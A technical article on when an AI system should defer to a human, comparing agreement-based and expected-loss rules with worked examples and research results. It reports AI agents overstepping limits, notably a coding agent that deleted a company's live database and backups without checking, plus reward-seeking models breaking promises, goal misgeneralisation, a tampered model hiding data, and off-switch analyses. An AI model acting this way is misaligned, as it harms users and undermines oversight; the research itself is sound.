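# Stakes-Weighted and Agreement-Based Rules for When an AI System Should Defer

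## The decision to act, refrain or ask

In AI safety, deferral means that an AI system hands a decision to a human or other overseer instead of acting on its own judgement. Deferral is needed because a system that acts for someone usually has an incomplete idea of what that person wants. When its instructions and training leave it unsure, it can act on its best guess, refrain, or ask. Asking helps prevent mistakes but takes up the human's time, and a system that asked whenever it was in doubt would be of little use.

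An AI system can use two kinds of rules to decide whether a doubt is serious enough that it should refrain or ask. Under agreement-based rules, the system acts if enough of its belief supports the action. Under stakes-weighted rules, the decision depends on how much harm would follow if the remaining doubt turned out to be justified. The two can conflict when a mistake is unlikely but ruinous, or likely but trivial.

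### Why training leaves the objective open

AI systems learn what to do from data such as examples, human ratings or a reward signal (a numerical score for behaviour), and that data usually fits more than one objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) illustrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer, because the two objectives no longer always earned the same reward.

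Researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the general condition for it: two versions of a learned model both score well on the training data but differ on new inputs, and which one training produces depends on the model's built-in leanings and on chance. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalised part of this. They define a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations available for training. They proved that if two such objectives diverge badly in other situations, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may return one that pursues the wrong objective in those situations, even with more data of the same kind.

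Language models have a version of the same problem. Many learn from a grader, an automated process that scores their outputs. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to do the intended task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by fine-tuning copies of OpenAI's o3, taken from checkpoints of a training run without safety training, on invented documents with opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty.

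In CoinRun the agent ended up with one objective, although nobody had chosen it. A system could instead give each candidate objective a probability and let its uncertainty affect what it does. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes something similar. It treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. Two reward functions that would lead to similar behaviour in the training environment then count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote, so a robot whose training contained no lava should not conclude that lava is harmless.

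### Hypotheses, losses and regret

A *hypothesis* is one candidate account of the intended objective (and, where stated, of how the world works) that fits the data so far. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities that a system gives its hypotheses after seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis $h$ given data $D$ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if it were true:

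$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$$

If all the surviving hypotheses predict the data equally well, $P(D \mid h)$ is the same for each of them and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Their relative probabilities therefore don't change. A hypothesis with a posterior of 3% may have started at 3%, with no evidence against it, and it will stay there until the system sees data that this hypothesis predicts better or worse than the others do, or asks someone.

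The *loss* $L(a, h)$ is a number for how bad it is to choose option $a$ if $h$ is true. An action is right under a hypothesis if taking it has a lower loss than not taking it. The *agreement mass* of an action is the total posterior probability of the hypotheses under which it is right, so it depends on which option has the lower loss under each hypothesis but not on the size of the difference. The *stakes* are how much would be lost if the system took the action and it turned out to be wrong, regardless of how probable that mistake is.

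*Regret* is the loss from the chosen option minus the loss from the best option under the same hypothesis:

$$R(a, h) = L(a, h) - \min_{a'} L(a', h)$$

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines regret similarly for reward, as the shortfall from what an optimal policy would have earned. Regret therefore excludes losses that no choice could have avoided. If every option loses 50 under some hypothesis, every option has zero regret under that hypothesis.

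### Refraining is not deferring

A system that refrains leaves the action undone without asking anyone, while one that defers hands the decision to someone else and follows the answer. Both can look like caution, and some research groups them together. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (systems that use software tools on a person's behalf) on 263 pairs of tasks, and counted both explicit refusals and requests for clarification as "abstention". That suits the paper's purpose, which was to catch agents that go ahead when they should not. In one test case, an agent cancels a flight before checking whether the traveller can be rebooked.

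The difference between refraining and deferring matters for a decision rule. Refraining forgoes whatever good the action would have done, and the system learns nothing from it. Deferring takes the time and effort of asking a question, but the action can still go ahead when it should.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action worth $U$ to a human but does not know $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it. If the human gives permission with probability $q$ regardless of $U$, waiting is worth $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ (the value of acting) and 0 (the value of switching off). Deferring can therefore be better than both only if the human's answer carries information about what the human wants.

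There is also more than one kind of asking. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents check with their users, has models choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. An agent lacks a fact if it does not know which of two reports the user means, and lacks permission if it knows which report but not whether it may permanently delete it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, likewise distinguish refusing a task from pausing within it. In the pause they recommend, the agent holds off only on the next step, states what is missing, and then asks a question, makes a single limited check or hands over to a human. They also argue that common benchmarks discourage such pauses, since an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked.

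### Counting dissent or weighing harm

Deferral could depend on how much of the system's belief counts against an action, or on how bad things would be if that part of its belief were correct. Both ideas appear in the literature, often stated as though they were obvious. Shah and colleagues suggest the plainest form of the agreement-based idea, which is to keep several models that fit the training data and defer to humans where they disagree. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) argues for considering stakes, on the grounds that a slightly uncertain action may be worth attempting if it is reversible, while the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if the action is irreversible.

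Current models have no common policy on when to act. Pochampally tested ten of them on pairs of scenarios designed to differ in a single feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean generated files out of a downloads folder, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. Across models, irreversibility lowered the rate of choosing to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, and higher stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, but its rate of acting did not change on any of the 12 stakes pairs. The ranges are rough because 13 of the 24 stakes and reversibility pairs also changed something else. On the pairs that changed only the intended feature, the effect of stakes fell from 41.7 points to 12.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose to 100 for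 Claude Opus 4.8.

### An assistant and a shared folder

A small example makes the conflict easier to examine. A user tells an AI assistant to clean up a shared project folder, and three hypotheses about what the user wants fit everything the assistant has seen:

- H1, with posterior 0.90: the user wants the folder tidy and small.
- H2, with posterior 0.07: the user wants it small, but colleagues look files up by name, so the names should stay as they are.
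- H3, with posterior 0.03: the folder is a record that has to remain intact.

The assistant can ask, which carries a penalty of 1 and reveals which hypothesis is true. It then takes the best option. In Case 1, the proposed action is to rename the files.

| Case 1: renaming files | H1 (0.90) | H2 (0.07) | H3 (0.03) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Refrain | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

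In Case 2 the proposed action is to delete an old archive that exists nowhere else.

| Case 2: deleting an archive | H1 (0.90) | H2 (0.07) | H3 (0.03) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 1000 |
| Refrain | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Renaming is right only under H1, so the agreement mass for proceeding in Case 1 is 90%. Deleting is right under both H1 and H2, so in Case 2 it is 97%. The more dangerous action has the wider agreement behind it. (Under every hypothesis some option loses nothing, so each entry in the tables is a regret as well as a loss.)

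Something close to Case 2 happened on April 24, 2026 to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, an AI coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which also deleted the company's live database and its backups. When the founder, Jer Crane, questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what produced the action. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Crane said that customers had lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect cars.

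The doubt at PocketOS was about how the storage system worked rather than what Crane wanted, which is why the definition of a hypothesis covers both. Railway, which hosted the data, later recovered it and changed its system so that users can undo such deletions for 48 hours. This change lowers the stakes of an agent's guess but doesn't make the guess more likely to be right.

### What the example takes for granted

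The assistant knows its posterior, and one of its three hypotheses is certainly true. Real agents are in a worse position. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. When such an agent reports a 3% chance of error, that figure may not be a well-founded probability.

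The example also measures all losses on one scale. The 5 under H1 is how bad an untidy or bloated folder is to someone who wants it clean, and the 1000 under H3 is how bad a destroyed record is to someone who needs it. The example stipulates that the second loss is 200 times the first, and nothing in the assistant's data would settle that ratio.

Finally, the overseer is assumed to always know the answer, to give it truthfully, and to be equally burdened by each question, however often the assistant asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. In their model, a robot that is fairly sure what the human wants does better not to wait for the human's decision if the human chooses badly enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a related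 result, that the robot never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational, but leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain when the human's rationality is limited. Competent adults are not perfect overseers either. The three annotators in Pochampally's study, all computer science students with AI experience, gave the same verdict on only 79 of 156 scenarios.

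## Agreement thresholds

An agreement threshold is the minimum agreement mass a system needs before it may act. To apply one, the system lists the hypotheses that fit its data and works out which action is right under each. For each action, it adds up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses under which that action is right, then picks the action with the largest total. If that total reaches the threshold, the system acts; if not, it asks. Because asking is the fallback, the only actions compared in the shared-folder example are proceeding and refraining.

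A threshold of 100% amounts to unanimity: the system acts only if the action is right under every hypothesis that still has any probability.

### Being right or saying "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning, in which a learner may decline to answer but must not answer wrongly. The learner starts with a class $H$ of functions that contains the true one. An adversary chooses the true function and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either gives an output or says "I don't know". A run fails if any output is off by more than a set tolerance, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a set limit. When the learner says "I don't know", it sees the correct answer, sometimes with noise. There must also be a bound on how often it can say this, since otherwise it could succeed by never answering.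 Saying "I don't know" is a form of deferral, since someone else then supplies the answer.

If $H$ is finite and the answers contain no noise, a simple method called enumeration works. The learner keeps every function that fits the answers so far and computes each one's output for the new input. If the outputs all match, the learner gives that output. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the answer and removes the functions that gave a different output. Each "I don't know" removes at least one function, so the learner can output it at most $|H| - 1$ times.

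Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. With ten patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. An owner who memorised the outcome for each group might need to see all 1,024, while one who uses enumeration says "I don't know" at most 89 times.

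*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) proves that a system can guarantee correct answers only if it abstains whenever the functions that fit its training examples give different outputs for an input. In those cases at least two answers are still possible, and a system that picks one may be wrong. The paper applies this principle to a program that translates English questions into database queries. Given translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", the program can translate "area of Ohio", because every mapping that fits those three examples gives the same result.

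Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that storing every surviving hypothesis can take exponential memory. Khani and colleagues avoid this by comparing only two mappings, chosen at random so that, with probability 1, the two agree on an input only if all the others do. On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, their program made no errors in the answers it gave and recovered 59% of the full queries.

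### The singleton example

Requiring unanimity can also make a learner defer extremely often. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, give an example in which exactly one $n$-bit string is positive and the rest are negative. The learner must classify strings as they arrive. There are $2^n$ hypotheses, one for each string that could be the positive one.

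When a new string arrives, one hypothesis labels it "positive" and all the rest label it "negative". Because they disagree, the learner has to say "I don't know". If the string turns out to be negative, the learner rules out one hypothesis and is in the same position with the next string. In the worst case, the positive string comes last, and the learner abstains $2^n - 1$ times before a single hypothesis is left, or 1,048,575 times for 20-bit strings. A learner allowed to guess can answer "negative" every time and will be wrong at most once.

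If all the hypotheses start out equally probable, the agreement mass behind "negative" on the first 20-bit string is about 99.9999%. Under a unanimity rule, the remaining one in a million is enough to make the system defer. Whether that is absurd depends on what the strings represent. Suppose each string is a file that the system might delete, and the positive string is the one file that nobody can replace. The guesser's single mistake is then to delete that file, and counting mistakes gives this the same weight as misfiling a receipt.

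### Tolerating some dissent

Sayedi and colleagues relax the unanimity requirement by letting the learner make up to $k$ mistakes. The learner gives the majority's answer if few enough of the surviving hypotheses disagree with it, and otherwise says "I don't know". When one mistake is allowed, the cutoff is the square root of $|H|$, so with a million hypotheses the learner answers if fewer than 1,000 disagree with the majority.

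Every "I don't know" now removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner can abstain at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. If it makes a mistake, the true hypothesis must be in the minority, which leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and the learner can finish by enumeration. The total is at most 2,000 abstentions, compared with 999,999 under unanimity. In general, the bound with $k$ permitted mistakes is $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$, so allowing a second mistake lowers it to 300.

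This result assumes that the learner sees the correct answer every time, even when it didn't ask. An assistant that deletes a file may never hear that a colleague needed it. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that see the correct answer only when they abstain. Its method keeps every classifier that it has not yet seen make a mistake, and when these agree, it gives their answer. When they disagree, it abstains at random with a small probability and otherwise picks one of their answers. The random abstentions help the method find and drop bad classifiers before they cause too many mistakes. Over $T$ rounds, the method makes on the order of $T^{\mu}$ mistakes and abstains about $T^{1-\mu}$ more times than the best error-free classifier, for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Gangrade and colleagues proved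 that no method can improve on both rates at once.

These methods weight every surviving hypothesis equally. A system with a posterior can instead weight each one by its probability, so that a 95% threshold is still met when hypotheses with a combined probability of up to 5% disagree.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an algorithm that requires unanimity only among hypotheses that are probable enough. An imitator learns to act like a human demonstrator in an environment that never restarts, so a mistake may be permanent. At each step, the imitator either chooses an action itself or asks the demonstrator to choose. Each hypothesis $\pi$ is a model of the demonstrator that assigns a probability to every action in every situation.

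At step $t$, the imitator first uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior weight $w(\pi \mid h_{<t})$ of every model, where $h_{<t}$ is the history before that step. Only the demonstrator's choices count as evidence, because the imitator's own actions provide no information about the demonstrator.

Next it ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps those that it will take seriously. This is the plausible set. The $n$-th model $\pi_n$ belongs to it if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all the models down to and including itself:

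$$\Pi^{\alpha} = \Big\{\pi_n : w(\pi_n \mid h_{<t}) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h_{<t})\Big\}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models in the set and makes the imitator more cautious. For each action, the imitator then finds the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it, and takes the action with that probability:

$$\pi^{i}(a \mid h_{<t}) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi^{\alpha}} \pi'(a \mid h_{<t})$$

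If the models disagree, these minimum values add up to less than 1. The imitator spends what is left over on asking, which it does with probability

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_{a} \pi^{i}(a \mid h_{<t})$$

Suppose the plausible set contains two models and there are two possible actions. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The lowest probabilities for the two actions are 0.5 and 0.3, so the imitator takes the first action 50% of the time, takes the second 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 20% of the time. If each model is instead certain of a single action, the imitator acts only when all the models in the set agree, and otherwise asks.

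Taking the minimum is what makes the imitator safe. While the true model is in the plausible set, the imitator can never choose an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. (The true model is very likely to stay in the set throughout if $\alpha$ is far below its prior probability.)

Unlike an agreement threshold, the plausible set tests each model separately and does not limit the total probability of the models it discards. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of 50% and a hundred others have 0.5% each. At $\alpha = 0.01$, all hundred fall just short of the cutoff, so the system acts on the leading hypothesis alone, even if all the others count against the action. Under a 95% agreement threshold, the system would ask in that case.

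### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues tried the algorithm on an invented travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by deciding on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are $3^{12}$ (about half a million) possible models of the demonstrator. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow the client's probabilities. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without one.

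With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average, over 20 random seeds, of 486.75 times in $2^{15}$ (32,768) steps, and no client quit. Clients need a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps on average, so these requests covered roughly 4% of the recommendations.

An example shows how cautious this setting is. After 1,000 steps in one run, the most probable model assigned a probability of 0.222 to a certain combination of features for the second client. The imitator used 0.111 because another model in the plausible set assigned that probability, even though that model was about four million times less probable than the top one.

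The experiment was an easy test, since the true demonstrator was among the half-million models by construction. The theory guarantees much less than the experiment achieved. Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often, but their bound on these queries is proportional to $\alpha^{-3}$, which here is $10^{42}$. They call this dependence unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

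### How many questions the truth may cost

Some of the growth in questions is unavoidable. In the discussion under Cohen's online post about the algorithm, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case with $N$ equally probable hypotheses about the demonstrator and $N$ decisions. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a different wrong hypothesis implies that the correct action would be catastrophic. One hypothesis therefore disagrees with all the rest at every decision, and the system can't tell when that hypothesis is right. To be safe it has to keep asking, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1 divided by the prior probability of the true hypothesis. With 100 hypotheses and a 95% agreement threshold, the system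 would never ask, and would take the catastrophic action with 99% agreement.

Cohen accepted the argument but thought the case was far-fetched. He expected that, at least early on, large groups of wrong models would fail on the same observation, so each answer would eliminate many of them at once.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied to Christiano with a rule that compares the total probability of the hypotheses supporting each of two actions. Suppose that malign hypotheses, which predict well until they can steer the system into harm, have a total prior probability of at most $\epsilon$, and that the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least $\delta$. The system takes the action with more probability if its lead is greater than $\epsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other action. Otherwise, it asks. Malign hypotheses can shift the balance by at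 most $\epsilon$, so when the lead is larger, the system would have chosen the same action without them. Under this rule, the system asks roughly $\log(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$ questions.

This gives a threshold a justification that a round number like 95% lacks. But $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are hard to know. Christiano saw a significant chance that $\epsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, in which case the system would again have to ask far too often.

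### Verdicts on the shared folder

The agreement mass for proceeding is 90% in Case 1 and 97% in Case 2. We can also use the plausible set to decide whether to proceed if we treat each hypothesis as a model of a user who would certainly choose the better of proceeding and refraining.

| Rule | Case 1: renaming files | Case 2: deleting an archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% threshold | Ask | Delete |
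| Unanimity | Ask | Ask |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | Ask | Delete |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | Ask | Ask |

At $\alpha = 0.05$, H2 stays in the plausible set because its 0.07 is more than 5% of 0.97. H3 drops out because its 0.03 is less than 5% of 1, so the assistant ignores the only hypothesis under which the archive matters. At $\alpha = 0.01$, all three stay in, and the assistant asks about both actions.

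Most users would probably want the assistant to rename files without asking and to ask before deleting the only copy of something, which is the opposite of what the 95% threshold produces. No fixed threshold can do both, because the first requires a threshold of 90% or lower and the second requires one above 97%. The plausible set has the same problem, since any $\alpha$ small enough to keep H3 also keeps H2.

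### Needless questions and missed warnings

A system that uses an agreement threshold may ask about a disagreement that hardly matters, as with the file names, where a mistake means a loss of 2 and asking means a loss of 1. It may also act when an unlikely hypothesis implies disaster, as with the archive, where it avoids a loss of 1 by not asking but risks a loss of 1,000. With a higher threshold, the system overlooks fewer of these risks but asks more needless questions.

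Needless questions are also more visible than destroyed records, because users notice them straight away. If the assistant's 3% is accurate, it will destroy a record about once in every 33 deletions like the one in Case 2, on average, and until then the lower threshold will seem to be working well. A developer who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints could easily set it too low.

The number of needless questions also depends on which actions count as the same. Suppose H1 were split into two hypotheses with 45% each, one in which the user prefers dates at the start of file names and one in which the user prefers them at the end. No single way of renaming would then have more than 45% support, although the user might hardly care which the assistant chose. The designer could treat both as "renaming", but deciding that the difference is trivial is already a judgement about stakes.

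### Mistakes that every hypothesis shares

Even a unanimity rule protects a system only if the truth is among its hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption a main weakness of their results and unrealistic in many settings. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) showed in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* that if the truth can differ from the best hypothesis on up to $l$ inputs, there are hypothesis classes for which any learner that abstains only a finite number of times can be forced into at least $l$ mistakes. Systems sometimes do better in practice. Khani and colleagues' program made no errors on the GeoQuery questions, even though the questions violated its assumptions.

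In a more recent study, *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four language models from different developers solve the same problems independently and compared their final answers. This agreement rule gives each model one vote instead of using a posterior. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and their shared answer was correct on 99.5% of those. When the rule required at least three models to agree, the panel answered 94% of the problems and was correct on 98.5% of those.

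On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the four models agreed on only 26 and were wrong on six of those, so their unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time. Liu found that the shared errors came from conventions that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. No agreement threshold can catch such an error, because all the models give the same wrong answer.

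Unanimity is stronger evidence when the hypotheses can go wrong in different ways. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. Correlated errors could weaken Shah and colleagues' proposal to train several models on the same data and defer where they disagree, because models that are too similar may agree on the wrong objective.

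### No measure of harm

The advantage of agreement-based rules is that nobody has to say how bad an outcome is, or how a destroyed record compares with an untidy folder. Multiplying all the losses under H3 by a million would not change the agreement mass.

Cohen and colleagues show that if an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. Earlier guarantees for imitators assumed a limit on how bad an outcome can be, but this one doesn't need to because it concerns only probabilities. They argue that people keep the worst outcomes extremely rare, so the rarity of an event under human control may itself be a sign of how bad it would be.

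*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a similar guarantee for a group of generative models. The designer assumes that at least $s$ of the models are safe but doesn't know which ones. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of the probabilities that all the models assign to it. After $R$ rejections, the algorithm abstains. Suppose one of three models has been tampered with and hides a credit card number in an image. The other two would almost never produce that exact image, so with $s = 2$ the algorithm almost always rejects it.

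The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. This bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs at once, so the designer doesn't have to define "unsafe". But the algorithm often abstains when the models' outputs overlap little, which can happen even when all the outputs are harmless.

Agreement thresholds don't account for the size of the harm, which also explains the result in Case 2. The agreement mass for deleting the archive is 97% whether the record is worth 10, 1,000 or a million to the people who need it, so with a 95% threshold the assistant deletes it every time.

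## Expected loss

The expected-loss rule brings the size of the harm into the decision. For each option $a$, the system multiplies the loss under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's posterior probability and adds up the results:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(a)] = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,L(a,h)$$

The system then picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Asking is one of the options, so it asks when every action it could take alone has a higher expected loss.

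In Case 1 of the shared-folder example, renaming the files loses 2 if H2 or H3 is true, so its expected loss is 0.07 × 2 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.2. In Case 2, deleting the archive loses 1,000 if H3 is true, so its expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30.

| | Case 1: renaming files | Case 2: deleting an archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss of proceeding | 0.2 | 30 |
| Expected loss of refraining | 4.5 | 4.85 |
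| Cost of asking | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict of the expected-loss rule | Rename | Ask |
| Verdict of a 95% threshold | Ask | Delete |

The rule reverses both verdicts of the 95% threshold. Refraining doesn't win in either case, though it can when questions are expensive enough.

The assistant would make the same decisions even if the estimated losses were wrong by a factor of almost 5 for renaming and almost 30 for the archive. It would ask about renaming only if a mistake caused a loss of more than 10, and it would delete the archive without asking only if the record were worth less than about 33.

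### A required agreement of 1 − c/L

In a simple case, the expected-loss rule reduces to an agreement threshold. Suppose that a right action costs nothing, a wrong one costs $L$ whichever hypothesis is true, and asking costs $c$ and always yields the right answer. If the agreement mass for an action is $p$, the expected loss of acting is $(1-p)L$. The system should ask when

$$(1-p)L > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

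Renaming, with $L = 2$ and $c = 1$, requires 50% agreement and has 90%. Deleting, with $L = 1000$ and the same $c$, requires 99.9% but has 97%. If a mistake is no worse than a question, the required agreement is zero or less, so asking is never worthwhile.

This formula goes back to early work on character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the decision rule with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) described the special case in which every error has the same loss, every rejection has a smaller fixed loss, and correct readings have none. Researchers now call the result Chow's rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which a classifier should reject an input whenever the expected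 loss of its prediction is at least $c$.

Under Chow's rule, a classifier with a loss of 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether the true probability of being correct is 88% or 96%, so a system can follow the rule without knowing its exact posterior. This helps less when the stakes vary, because the cutoff varies with them. For example, an assistant that handles both file names and archives has to distinguish 97% confidence from 99.9%.

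Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Suppose that lowering the confidence threshold from 96% to 95% lets a system act in 1,000 more cases. If its probabilities are accurate, the chance of error in each of those cases is between 4% and 5%, so the change adds 40 to 50 errors on average. A developer can work this out without checking any answers, but would still need to know how much harm those errors would do.

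### The cost ratio behind a fixed threshold

The formula also works in reverse. A developer who chooses an agreement threshold $\tau$ has implicitly set the cost of an error relative to the cost of a question:

$$\frac{L}{c} = \frac{1}{1-\tau}$$

| Agreement threshold | Implied cost of an error, in questions |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 100% (unanimity) | No finite number |

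A fixed threshold is thus the expected-loss rule when every error causes the same loss. At a 95% threshold, that loss is 20 times the loss from asking a question. In the shared folder, that figure is ten times too high for a bad file name and fifty times too low for a lost record.

The expected-loss rule approaches unanimity as $L$ grows without bound. For any finite $L$, some probability of error is small enough to ignore. In the singleton example, unanimity made the learner defer over a chance of error of about one in a million. Under the expected-loss rule, deferring there is worthwhile only if a mistake is more than about a million times as bad as asking a question.

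The formula no longer applies if the loss from a mistake differs between the dissenting hypotheses. Suppose that renaming files would also break the links inside a permanent record, so that the loss in Case 1 rises from 2 to 500 under H3 but stays at 2 under H2. The expected loss of renaming then rises from 0.2 to 15.14, so the assistant should ask, even though the agreement mass is still 90%. The assistant has to know which hypotheses dissent, not just their total probability.

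### Cost-sensitive classification

Machine learning researchers know the same idea as cost-sensitive classification, in which different errors have different penalties. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment of $x$ dollars. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank $0.02x$, and approving a fraudulent one loses $x$. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which Elkan counts as a loss of \$20, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth \$20 because it may prevent more fraud.

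With these figures, the bank should approve a payment if the probability of fraud is at most

$$\frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}$$

The bank should refuse a \$10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, and a \$10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. For example, it should approve a \$10 payment with a 35% chance of fraud but refuse a \$10,000 payment with a 5% chance.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known German credit dataset comes with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan calls this incoherent because refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's money whoever the applicant is.

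The table's entries are regrets, so it leads to the right decisions even though its totals are wrong. Subtracting the same amount from every option under one hypothesis lowers all the expected losses equally, so their order doesn't change. A system can work with either losses or regrets, as long as it uses the same measure for asking. When the overseer always knows the answer, asking has a regret of exactly $c$ under every hypothesis, so the system should ask when the expected regret of its best action exceeds $c$.

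Developers often account for the severity of different errors by changing the proportions of the training examples. Elkan instead recommends training on the data as they are, then calculating the best decision from the resulting probabilities and the severity of each error. An assistant built this way can adjust without retraining when the stakes change, for example because a backup now exists.

### An overseer who can be wrong

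So far $c$ has covered only the user's time and effort. If the user sometimes gives a wrong answer, asking also carries the expected loss from that answer. Suppose the overseer is right with probability $q$ and an overseer's mistake costs $L$, just like the system's. Asking then costs $c + (1-q)L$, and the system should ask when

$$p < q - \frac{c}{L}$$

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for a small language model that has finished working on a problem and can either answer or pass it to a larger model. If an error carries a loss of 1, passing the problem on carries a loss of 0.15, and the larger model is right 90% of the time, the small model should answer only if its confidence is at least 75%. If the larger model were always right, the threshold would be 85%.

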